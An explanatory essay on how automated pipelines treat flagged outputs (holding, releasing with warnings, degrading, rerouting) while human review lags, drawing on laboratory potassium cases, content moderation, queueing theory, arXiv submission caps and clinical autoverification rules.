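# What an AI pipeline should do with contested outputs while human review lags

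## What is a contested output, and what can be done with it while it waits?

Many organisations now use software to produce test results, posts, trading orders and written answers, and other software to check them. Doubtful cases often go to a person, who may not reach them for hours or days. A *contested output* is one that an automated check, a user or a second system has flagged as possibly wrong or harmful and that no human reviewer has yet judged. Its *interim treatment* is what the pipeline does with it between the flag and the reviewer's decision. Review delays existed before generative AI, which has added to them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, a surge that trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Naito argues that review stays substantive only while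 reviewers have enough time for the work.

Blood potassium results show how both waiting and releasing can hurt someone. Too much or too little potassium can stop the heart. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if cells burst while a nurse draws or transports a sample (haemolysis), the measured potassium will be too high. Laboratories flag such samples. *Hemolysis Holdup* (Lehman, 2017) describes a 72-year-old man with heart failure and kidney disease who went to an emergency department because he felt weak. His potassium was 7.4 milliequivalents per litre, against a normal range of 3.5 to 5.0, and the laboratory noted that the sample was haemolysed. The emergency physician thought the high result was an artefact and ordered a repeat. A second doctor saw mild electrocardiogram changes that high potassium could have caused, but did not start treatment before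 the repeat result arrived. It was 8.4, and almost immediately the man's heart stopped. Staff resuscitated him, and he eventually went home.

Acting on the first number would also have been risky. *A Fatal Twist in Pseudohyperkalemia* (Devera, Barnes and Lewis, 2024) describes a 54-year-old man with chest pain whose potassium read 5.9. The laboratory reported that this sample was also haemolysed, but the treating physician missed the note and gave him several drugs that lower potassium. He also received amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. Severe potassium deficiency probably triggered the cardiac arrest that killed him.

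No simple correction would have made either reading reliable. In one retrospective study that Devera and colleagues cite, haemolysis raised measured potassium by between 0.7 and 4.6 units, with an average of 1.9. A reading of 5.9 could therefore have reflected a true value anywhere from 5.2, which is slightly high, to 1.3, which is dangerously low. The electrocardiograms were better guides. The first man's tracing was consistent with high potassium, and the second man's showed signs of low potassium. Lehman concludes that the second doctor in the first case probably should have treated before the repeat result arrived, because the tracing supported it and the risk of treatment was relatively low. Both cases were published because they went badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such cases occur.

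### From output to decision

The pipeline has the same steps in most fields. A system produces an output, a check flags it, the case enters a queue, a person decides, and staff or software carry out the decision or reverse what happened in the meantime. However, some outputs are released before they are flagged and others after, and this order matters a good deal.

Laboratory software can hold a result before any doctor sees it, but holding a social media post usually means taking down something people can already see. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom based partly on discussions with six services, describes the typical sequence. Software compares each upload with databases of known prohibited material and blocks any match. Everything else goes live, typically within seconds. Classifiers (programs trained to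 recognise likely violations) and user reports then pick out suspicious posts, which wait for a moderator.

*Admission* is the decision whether to place a flagged output in the human review queue, and some flagged outputs are not admitted. In a case from the Philippines, a Facebook user reported a video as misinformation. Meta, Facebook's owner, did not prioritise the report for human review and closed it, according to *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. A person looked at the post only after the user appealed.

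Such triage is necessary because there are far more posts than reviewers can read. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. The paper models the software's part in moderation as three separate decisions: whether to keep or remove a post for the time being, whether to admit it to the review queue, and which waiting post a free reviewer sees next. The first decision is the interim treatment, and a platform has to make it even for a post that no reviewer will ever open.

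How much the reviewer can still achieve depends on what the pipeline did with the output during the wait. If it held an output that the reviewer then approves, the recipient gets it late. If it released one that the reviewer then rejects, someone must take down the post or correct the report, but that can't undo what people have already done because of it.

### The interim treatments

To *hold* an output is to withhold it until a person has reviewed it. At Cork University Hospital in Ireland, the laboratory's software replaced a test result with the words "Sample hemolyzed" whenever haemolysis (the rupture of red blood cells) exceeded the analyser manufacturer's limit for that test. This is sensible when the damage happened in the tube and a fresh sample will be clean, but it was not for the patient described in *Challenges of providing biochemistry results in a patient with Evans syndrome*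 (Rico Ríos, Bransfield and colleagues, 2023). Her immune system was destroying her red cells inside her body, so fresh samples were nearly always haemolysed too. The software kept blocking her kidney results while doctors suspected that her kidneys were failing. It later appeared that two of those measures had risen about fivefold by her fifth day in hospital.

To *release with a warning* is to deliver the output at once, marked as unreviewed or doubtful. One example is the potassium of 5.9 that reached the doctor with a haemolysis note. It also shows the method's weakness, which is that it depends on the warning reaching the reader along with the number. Devera and colleagues suggest that laboratory staff telephone, page or text the care team, and that the records system confirm that someone has acknowledged the message. They also mention holding affected results altogether.

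*Degrading* an output means releasing it with less reach, detail, size or capability than usual. The original of the Philippine video paired footage of a Serbian protest with chants for a former president. When a Meta classifier flagged it, Meta temporarily showed it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States, without first having to decide whether it was false. The video still drew about 100,000 views.

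*Rerouting* a case means sending it to a checker other than the overloaded reviewers, such as a repeat test, a second model or an auction. The second blood sample in Lehman's case is one example, and stock exchanges provide another. Under the LULD Plan, the "limit up, limit down" rules for US shares, a bid below a stock's lower price band or an offer above its upper one is displayed as unexecutable. If prices stay at a band, trading stops for five minutes. The stock then reopens through an auction on its main exchange, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. Buyers and sellers set a price together, so no official has to rule on the suspect one.

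Every wait also needs a *default on expiry*, which is what happens to an output that has not been reviewed when its time limit runs out. On US exchanges, if the orders at the band are not filled or cancelled within 15 seconds, the five-minute pause follows. On Meta, by contrast, a post that outside fact-checkers have not picked up drops out of their referral queue after seven days, without a rating. Because of the volume of posts, the fact-checkers never rated this video, though they had rated several similar ones false.

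Pipelines often combine these treatments. In Lehman's case the laboratory released the number with a warning and also rerouted the question to a second sample, and it was the doctors who held something back, namely the treatment. The Cork laboratory, on the patient's ninth day, replaced its all-or-nothing block with a graded rule that drew on a direct measurement of the haemoglobin released into her blood:

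- Below the manufacturer's limit, the result went out as an ordinary number.
- Above that limit but below a second limit taken from another laboratory's study, which was higher for most tests, it went out as a "guide value" with advice to interpret it cautiously.
- Above both limits, the laboratory withheld it and told the doctors to call the consultant.

Under the new rule, the laboratory withheld 13% of her results, down from 51%. This let her doctors follow her kidney function and decide on dialysis with more confidence. She later died of complications of her disease and its treatment, and one patient's case is not enough to tell whether graded release improves survival.

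### Two errors, and why most flags can be false

A pipeline can release a bad output or withhold a good one. Ofcom describes the tradeoff between these errors on online platforms. If reported posts stay up until a moderator sees them, platforms remove fewer harmless posts by mistake, but harmful ones stay up longer and more people see them.

The balance depends heavily on what share of flagged outputs are bad, which people tend to overestimate. As an invented example, suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, and a check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The same calculation applies to other numbers.

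| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The check classifies about 95% of all outputs correctly, but 495 of the 585 outputs it flags are *false positives*, outputs that were fine, so only 15% of its flags are right. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of bad outputs before any check, is low. Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the good ones produces more flags than catching most of the bad ones.

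In symbols, let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of bad outputs that the check catches and *f* the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged output is bad is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the base rate rises to 10% and the check stays the same, there are 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so two in three flags are correct. If the base rate falls to one in a thousand, fewer than one in fifty are correct. A check that works well on a batch full of errors can therefore send reviewers mostly false flags when it runs on a batch with few errors.

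Holding all 585 flagged outputs stops 90 bad ones but delays 495 good ones, while releasing them all lets the 90 bad ones through. Either may be the right choice, since one bad output can do more damage than hundreds of delays, or far less. No interim treatment affects the 10 bad outputs that the check missed. A stricter check would catch some of them, but it would usually also flag more good outputs and lengthen the queue.

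A flag may also concern something other than the conclusion people draw from the output. Lehman's laboratory flagged the condition of the sample. The emergency physician assumed that the high reading must therefore be wrong, but the flag did not establish that. The repeat reading was higher, either because the laboratory had misjudged the haemolysis or because the patient's potassium had risen between samples.

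### What differs from case to case

Some releases cannot be undone. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. They argue that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while irreversible or high-impact ones still need human review. It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. A laboratory can correct a potassium result in seconds, so its release looks reversible, but nobody can take back the insulin that a doctor gave because of it. Reversibility depends on what the recipient does with the output and how soon. Waiting can also be irreversible, as it was for Lehman's patient, who lost time that a later result could not restore.

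The speed at which harm builds up matters too. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a harmful post does a fixed amount of harm in every period that it stays up, and a benign post provides a fixed benefit, which is lost if the post is removed. Each type of post also has a lifetime, after which nobody views it. Suppose a post does 3 units of harm per period and has a lifetime of 10 periods. If a reviewer removes it after 4 periods, it has already done 12 units of harm, and the removal prevents another 18. After the tenth period, review prevents nothing. The steady rate is a simplification. Meta told the Oversight Board that most views come within the first few days, so for many posts a late review prevents less harm than the model implies. The model fits an injection of the wrong drug even less well, since much of the harm may happen at once.

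Good outputs lose value while they are held. A potassium reading describes a patient at one moment, and a price may be stale within seconds, but a patent application can wait longer. A hold becomes worse than release when this loss exceeds the harm that release would do.

The people who choose the interim treatment often don't bear its consequences. False high potassium readings can expose emergency patients to longer stays, higher costs and repeat blood draws (Wilson, Adelman and colleagues, 2020, *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department*). On Facebook, leaving a false video up harms the people who see it, while demoting it harms the person who posted it. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without telling users or letting them appeal. Careful review also burdens third parties, because every extra minute a reviewer spends on one case delays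 all the cases behind it (*Queue & AI*, 2026).

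## Why does human review fall behind, and what does a backlog do to its quality?

A reviewer who is fast enough on average can still keep people waiting for hours. Flagged cases arrive irregularly, some take much longer than others, and idle time in a quiet hour can't be used to review cases that arrive later. The length of the waits depends mainly on how close the reviewer is to being busy all the time.

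### The arithmetic of a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from two rates. The *arrival rate* is the number of cases that enter the queue per hour. The *service rate* is the number a reviewer can complete per hour when there is always work to do. *Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. A reviewer who receives 8 cases an hour and can clear 10 has a utilisation of 80% and is idle for a fifth of the time.

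In the simplest model, one reviewer takes cases in the order in which they came. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary a good deal, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

For the reviewer who clears 10 cases an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to decision | Mean number of undecided cases |
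|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |
| 11 | 110% | no stable value | grows by about 1 an hour |

Going from 8 to 9.9 arrivals an hour adds less than a quarter to the reviewer's work, but the average case takes twenty times as long. An organisation that wants decisions within half an hour on average must pay for a reviewer who is idle for a fifth of the day, which can look like waste in a budget. At 11 arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies because arrivals exceed capacity. The backlog grows by about 40 cases every 40-hour week until arrivals fall, capacity rises or somebody drops cases.

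The last column of the table follows from *Little's law*, which John Little proved in 1961. In any stable queue, the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends in the queue. The law holds even if cases arrive irregularly, and it doesn't depend on the order in which the reviewer takes them. Most organisations know how many cases they have open, and the many that don't measure the delay can use the law to calculate it. If a team has 4,500 open cases, and both receives and decides 300 a day, the average case takes 15 days.

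Surges have long after-effects for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer who can handle 10 cases an hour receives 12 an hour for one eight-hour day and finishes 16 cases behind. If arrivals then drop to 8 an hour, the reviewer catches up in about a day. If they drop only to 9.5, catching up takes four days.

### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

These formulas assume a steady flow. Naito asks what happens when the flow keeps growing, in fields such as patents and academic publishing where anyone may submit. Let *V* be the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time that each needs for a proper review, and *C* the reviewer time available. Review can be substantive only while

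*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

If an office has 100 reviewer hours a week and each case needs half an hour, it can properly review 200 cases a week. If 300 arrive, it must leave 100 unread or cut the time for each to 20 minutes.

The number of items doesn't fully measure the work of reviewing them. A patent application with three claims (the numbered statements of what the applicant wants to protect) and ten pages takes much less time than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. Reviewers also do more than decide whether a statement is right. They first have to work out whether it is, say, a measurement or a guess, and afterwards act on their decision, perhaps by drafting a reasoned rejection. More accurate AI may shorten the judging, but much of the other work remains.

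Naito proves that if load grows by a fixed percentage each year, it eventually overtakes any capacity that grows by a fixed amount. The idea behind the proof is simple. Compound growth adds more every year than it did the year before, while an office that hires the same number of people each year always adds the same amount. A rising curve of this kind crosses any straight line, however far above it the line starts. If capacity begins at *s* times the load, load grows at a yearly rate *g*, and each year's hiring adds a share *a* of the original capacity, then overload begins at the time *t* that solves

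(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*).

An office with twice the capacity it needs and a load that grows 30% a year runs out of capacity after 2.6 years if it doesn't hire. If each year it hires 15% of its original staff, it lasts about 4.7 years. Doubling a fixed capacity adds only 2.6 years, because the load doubles in that time, and even a permanent 95% cut in load adds only 11.4. Slower growth instead multiplies the time that remains. If growth falls from 30% to 15%, the office without hiring lasts five years instead of 2.6.

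The algebra is sound, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to make a forecast for a real office. The paper calls the capacity constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis" and has no direct evidence that the time needed per item is growing. The 30% figure is illustrative. The argument also holds only if growth continues for years, so a one-off jump in submissions would not be enough.

### How fast is volume rising?

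The surge in Japanese patent filings mentioned in the previous section looks more like a one-month jump. Tables in the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) confirm the size of the surge. They also include combined totals for patents and utility models, a simpler form of protection. Those filings were about 51,600 higher in 2025 than in 2024. Roughly all of the increase came in December, so the other eleven months were flat overall. The tables don't show the cause, so they can't confirm the link to AI drafting.

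It is also too early to see how the surge affected examination. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026*, a law firm's commentary on the office's report, notes no major change in how long applicants wait for an examiner's first response. But the status report covers 2025, and the surge came in December of that year.

Submissions have risen more steadily at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, mostly before peer review. arXiv holds every submission until volunteer moderators have looked at it. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Thomas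 Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result (quoted in Gault, 2026).

AI accounts for some of this growth, though it is hard to say how much. Kusumegi and colleagues studied more than two million preprints in 2025 and found that authors who adopted large language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Naito cites this study and points out that each increase happens only once per author. These increases produce growth year after year only while more authors adopt the tools or the tools keep improving.

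### Limiting what enters the queue

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. It had already tried narrower measures. Its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, which moves the checking to journals and conferences. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors also risk a year's suspension if there is incontrovertible evidence that they submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Boboris describes the new limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

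Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the limit's first month. That was 4% more than in September. We can't tell from one month how many papers the limit kept out, because nobody knows how many would have arrived without it. But the total can keep rising under the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. New people can also start submitting. Naito treats a per-person limit as stopping growth in volume once submitters reach it, but that is true only if the number of submitters stops growing too.

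Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit itself. Someone with AI tools and automated laboratory equipment may now go from question to result in days, and she still considers this human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She complains that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author whose first two papers are rejected must wait until the next month.

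Naito proposes a more elaborate system that limits the review work entering the queue without anyone judging the content of submissions. It avoids such judgements because an AI judge would bring back the errors that review is meant to catch, and a human judge would use up the time the system is meant to save. Software counts features such as claims, pages and references, and divides each count by the usual number in that field. It raises any ratio below 1 to 1, then multiplies the ratios together. An application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

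Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Someone who exceeds a score threshold or a personal allowance must first spend time, for example by waiting at an office that checks identity documents at the start and the end. With a base time of two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold would require sixteen hours. The scheme uses time instead of money because a fee high enough to restrain a rich applicant would shut out many others. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, say 100 a week, and carry over unfinished work.

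This protects reviewers from having to rush, but it does not guarantee a short queue. The backlog still grows if the office admits more than 100 hours of work a week, so the office must also ration admission (the section on scarce reviewer time covers rules for doing so according to the backlog). Waiting also would not deter anyone with much to gain. In the paper's example, a submission is worth 10,000 to an applicant who can pay someone 30 an hour to wait and whose score doubles the base time. That applicant would give up only if the base time exceeded 166 hours.

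Naito's waiting scheme raises considerable ethical problems. Waiting is harder for people who are disabled, poor or far from an office, while richer applicants can hire others to wait. Identity checks create personal records, and long delays may breach legal rights to a timely decision. A limit on filings would be especially hard to justify in courts, where access is a right. Naito acknowledges these problems, presents the scheme only as proof that a system can meet the requirements, and says any less burdensome mechanism should replace it.

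In a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values, combining a submission limit with the scoring system postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. If applicants learned to get round the score within about six years, the combination lasted longer than stronger review alone in fewer than half of the runs. Even when it worked, demand was twice capacity after ten years in the median run. Since no institution has tried the scheme, these figures only show what follows from the assumptions.

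### Why faster handling can mean longer waits

Instead of limiting what comes in, an organisation can use AI to deal with each case faster. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show why this can backfire. Waiting time depends on how much handling times vary as well as on their average. For random arrivals and a single team, a standard result called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before anyone starts on a case:

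mean wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × mean handling time.

Here *ρ* is utilisation, and *c*² measures the spread of handling times (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The simplest model has *c*² = 1. At 8 arrivals an hour, the formula then gives a wait of 24 minutes, which plus the six-minute review equals the half hour in the table. If every review took exactly six minutes, *c*² would be zero and the wait would fall to 12 minutes. A few very long reviews would lengthen the wait, even if the average review still took six minutes.

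AI help tends to produce such long cases. Checking an AI draft is usually quick, but some errors get past the check and come back later as complaints or repairs that take hours. In the paper's illustration, a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation. With AI, the check takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks return with rework. The average falls to 0.85 hours, while *c*² rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

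Whether AI shortens the wait depends on how busy the team is. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. With nine tasks every ten hours, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because even a small saving in average time per task greatly shortens the wait when a team is that close to its limit. The waits are equal when the manual team is busy about 76% of the time.

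In the half-busy team, AI adds about nine minutes of waiting and saves nine minutes of handling, so a task takes about 93 minutes either way. These numbers are illustrative, and different amounts of rework would change them. To find out whether AI saves time, an organisation has to follow cases after they leave the reviewer and count the time people later spend on repairs. If customers or another department do those repairs, the AI system will look faster than it is.

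### What overloaded reviewers do

So far the reviewer has checked every case with the same care. Bartolucci and Vivo also model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it is wrong, and then decides whether to check it. A check is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds

*θ* / (*κK*),

where *K* is the cost of an error that gets through, *κ* measures how quickly checking finds errors, and *θ* is the cost of the delay that an extra unit of checking time causes to everyone else in the queue. As the queue gets busier, *θ* rises and so does the threshold. In one example, risky drafts become more common while the number of arrivals stays the same. The added checking and rework congest the queue, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which the reviewer would have checked before, now passes without a check.

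In this model, skipping the check is the reviewer's best choice once the delay to other cases is counted, even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased. Some of the best evidence on whether real reviewers behave this way comes from patent offices. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), whose work Naito cites, studied promotions that reduce the hours an examiner may spend on each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promotion changes other things about the job too, but added experience is not an obvious reason to search less.

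Overload can also cause delay. Harhoff and Wagner (2009), whom Naito also cites, studied more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office and found that examination took longer when the office was busier at the time of filing. The queue grows when an institution protects the time for each case. Requiring a fixed number of decisions instead makes review less thorough, which is harder to notice because the backlog can look healthy.

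Missed errors barely show up in the statistics either. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 outputs a week, of which 2% are wrong, and catch 90% of the errors, so they find 18 and miss 2. Volume then rises to 1,500 with the same error rate, and the hurried reviewers catch only 60%. They still find 18, so the weekly report looks the same, but now they miss 12. An organisation can detect this by inserting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers find, a kind of audit that Naito recommends.

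Reviewers also tend to miss what they seldom see. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people doing visual searches miss a disproportionate share of targets when targets are rare. Reading a report is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. It is still a concern for queues in which most flags are false, because a reviewer may approve dozens of harmless cases between bad ones. More accurate AI would make the bad ones even rarer. In a 2025 analysis, Bastani and Cachon found that organisations have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate.

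*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can occur without time pressure, and trust in AI is one of its main causes. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output has often failed to reduce the bias, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Naito cites. Fatigue adds to the problem, because tired people check less carefully and a team's real capacity falls as its workload rises.

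Some reviewers eventually approve things they have not read. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, reports on an industry panel in New Zealand whose members described the pressure on reviewers. Someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. By the panelists' account, the person who wrote a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and those shares have now reversed. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". These are the panelists' impressions, not measurements. On-screen warnings can also be dismissed unread. At Citigroup, a trader could dismiss 711 alerts without scrolling through them all.

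An estimated 21% of the peer reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, were entirely AI-generated, according to a *Nature* report that Naito cites. Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found that about one in twenty papers that passed peer review in 2025 at two other leading conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Neither figure proves that overload was the cause, since reviewers may never have checked references carefully, and a person with plenty of time may still give a tedious task to a chatbot.

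The law nevertheless relies on attentive reviewers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems by people who can monitor the system, detect and deal with anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias. However, it sets no minimum time per output and no maximum number of outputs per person, so it depends on reviewers having enough time. The Act's 2024 text applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, moves that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

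### Can better tools keep up?

AI can help reviewers as well as the people who send them work, and if it helps reviewers enough, no backlog forms. In Naito's mathematics, when capacity also grows by a percentage each year, load overtakes it only if load grows faster. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and whose load grows 30% a year, keeps up for 8.7 years if its capacity grows 20% a year, and indefinitely if its capacity grows 30% or more. Naito doubts that review by trained people can grow that fast, because AI assistance speeds up each reviewer only by some limited factor. But that limit is an assumption, and tools that improve every year could raise the factor for quite a while.

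Bartolucci and Vivo's equations show how much an AI tool would have to help a reviewer who clears 10 cases an hour but receives 11. Suppose the tool reduces the average human time per case from 6 minutes to 5.1, including all later rework. The queue becomes stable once at least 61% of cases go through the tool, and if all of them do, utilisation falls from 110% to 93.5%. If the tool saves only half a minute per case, the reviewer still faces more than 60 minutes of work an hour, even when every case goes through it. The speed at which the AI produces its first draft doesn't affect these results.

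Better tools alone are most likely to be enough where a computer can check whether an output is correct without human judgment, or where the institution controls how much work comes in. A hospital whose doctors use AI for diagnosis has a workload that depends on its number of patients, whereas a patent office has to take whatever applicants send. Better tools alone may also be enough in fields with stable volume. In Naito's simulation, limits on submissions rarely made a difference where volume grew by 5% a year or less.

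More accurate AI can still lead to more errors if it also brings in more work. If applications to an agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

How far human review falls behind depends heavily on whether a person has to look at every item. Naito assumes that a person must do so in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, because someone must answer for those mistakes and an AI check would itself need checking. An institution could instead let software settle the clear cases and have people examine the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. Human work would then grow more slowly than volume, but somebody would have to accept responsibility for mistakes in cases that no person saw. Clinical laboratories already do this when they let computer rules release results that no technologist has looked at.

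## How do clinical laboratories treat results that need a second look?

In *autoverification*, a computer uses rules to release laboratory results without a technologist looking at them. Analysers send their measurements to *middleware*, software that connects the machines to the laboratory's records. The middleware checks each result against the laboratory's own rules. A result that passes goes straight to the patient's record, and one that fails waits for a technologist or specialist.

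Laboratories adopted these rules partly because checking every result by hand had stopped working well. Titus (2022) reports a talk by Darci Block, co-director of the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which tests about 8,000 specimens a day. Block said that verifying results by hand was so monotonous that it tired staff and made mistakes more likely.

### One blood sample's route through the rules

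In 2023 the university hospital in Çanakkale, Türkiye, introduced autoverification for its chemistry tests and immunoassays, which use antibodies to measure hormones, vitamins and similar substances. Çinpolat (2026) sets out the rules in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*. The middleware applies all its rules to a result at once. If the result fails any of them, it goes to a specialist with the name of the rule it failed.

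Some rules cover the machine and the sample. Staff regularly run control material through each analyser, and if the readings are too far from the expected value, the middleware stops releasing results for that test. It also holds a result if the analyser reports a problem such as a clot or traces of the previous sample. The analyser also measures haemolysis, and each chemistry test has its own haemolysis limit.

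Other rules check the number itself against a range. For most tests, the laboratory uses the range expected in healthy people, widened by the error that quality standards allow. It originally did this for potassium too. During a trial of about six months, specialists kept checking results alongside the software and noticed that small disturbances, such as unstable voltage, were slightly shifting some electrolyte results, which the rules still passed. The laboratory then went back to the narrower range for potassium and the other electrolytes.

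The middleware also checks for implausible combinations of results. A potassium above 7 with a low calcium suggests contamination with EDTA, an additive in some collection tubes. A potassium above 6 with very low glucose and little haemolysis suggests that the sample stood too long before analysis.

Finally, a *delta check* compares the result with the patient's previous one, if there is one from the past 90 days. The middleware holds the result if the percentage change exceeds the *reference change value*,

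*z* × √2 × √(*a*² + *w*²).

Here *a* is the variation from the analyser and *w* is the natural variation within one person, both in per cent. The factor √2 appears because both results vary, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% confidence level. If *a* were 3% and *w* were 4%, the limit would be 13.9%. Çanakkale's limit for potassium is 14.4%, so a rise from 4.0 to 4.6 fails even though 4.6 is normal. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that varies widely, the limit is 95.1%. With a 95% limit, about one comparison in twenty will fail by chance when the patient's condition has not changed.

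Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed the delta check in 1974 to find specimens labelled with the wrong patient's name, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. But a large change from the patient's previous result can also mean that the patient is getting better or worse, or that the sample has clotted or contains fluid from a drip, as the Croatian guidance *Post-analytical laboratory work* points out. MedicalLab Management (2016) cites a College of American Pathologists study which found that the check was less effective at catching misidentified specimens than people had assumed. In a Croatian survey, *The concurrence of the current postanalytical phase management with the national recommendations*, 70 of 118 laboratories did not use delta checks.

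Laboratories differ in how they handle *critical values*, results so abnormal that the patient may be in immediate danger. In Çanakkale, staff notify the clinician, and a specialist then verifies the result by hand. *Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification* (Starks, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Iowa's hospital releases critical values automatically if no other rule flags them, and staff also telephone the ward. Iowa's approach seems better where the other checks are reliable, because an extreme result needs urgent attention but is not necessarily doubtful.

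### Holding part of a report

A laboratory rarely has to hold back every result from a sample. A blood count, for example, includes the total white cell count, the haemoglobin and the platelet count. Doctors often also order a *differential*, which sorts the white cells by type. An analyser may count the cells correctly but have trouble sorting them.

Beaumont Laboratory's *Hematology Autoverification Policy* (2019), from a hospital in Royal Oak, Michigan, lists which results each rule holds back. One rule applies when the analyser flags possible abnormal lymphocytes or blasts, immature white cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The middleware then holds the counts of each type of white cell and orders a slide for a technologist to examine under a microscope, followed by a second-level review. The rule's hold list does not include the total white cell count, haemoglobin or platelets, so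 the laboratory can apparently release those results before the slide is examined.

However, according to the policy's first page, any instrument flag stops autoverification so a technologist can review the results and the sample. On that reading, nothing from the flagged sample goes out automatically, and the list only shows the technologist which numbers are in doubt. The document doesn't make clear which reading is correct. Iowa's practice is clearer. Starks and colleagues state that some flags there hold only the differential, while the rest of the blood count is released automatically.

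The scope of Beaumont's holds depends on what might be wrong:

| What triggers the rule | What the rule holds |
|---|---|
| Possible blasts or abnormal lymphocytes | The differential |
| Unclear separation of white cells, when a differential was ordered | The differential and the total white cell count |
| Red cells sticking together | The whole blood count |
| Haemoglobin more than 3 units away from a result in the past ten days | The whole blood count and related tests |
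| A critical result on a sample that may not be registered to a patient | Everything |

A sudden change in haemoglobin casts doubt on every result from the sample because the blood may belong to someone else. Under the policy, the technologist looks for other explanations, such as a transfusion, surgery or a clot in the sample. The new number may be right if the patient has had a transfusion or surgery, but a clot would make the count unreliable.

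At the Mayo Clinic, the middleware holds a potassium result from a haemolysed sample but releases the other results from the same panel, and the laboratory requests a new sample for the potassium alone. Block's general principle is to hold a result only when a technologist can do something useful with it, such as check for a clot or repeat the test with a different volume. Otherwise, she said, the laboratory is "possibly just delaying results".

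Partial holds need more rules than simple ones, and rules can fail unnoticed. After the Mayo Clinic installed new equipment, a technologist saw that the middleware had not held a result from a haemolysed sample. The new instrument used a different message for haemolysis, which the old rules didn't cover, and the fault affected three tests. The laboratory could have found it by running more real samples through the whole system. A simulation could miss such a fault if it supplies the message the rules expect. Beaumont's staff test their rules every year and after any relevant change. They check, for instance, that a white cell count of 2.0 passes and one of 1.94 fails.

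### How many results should pass automatically?

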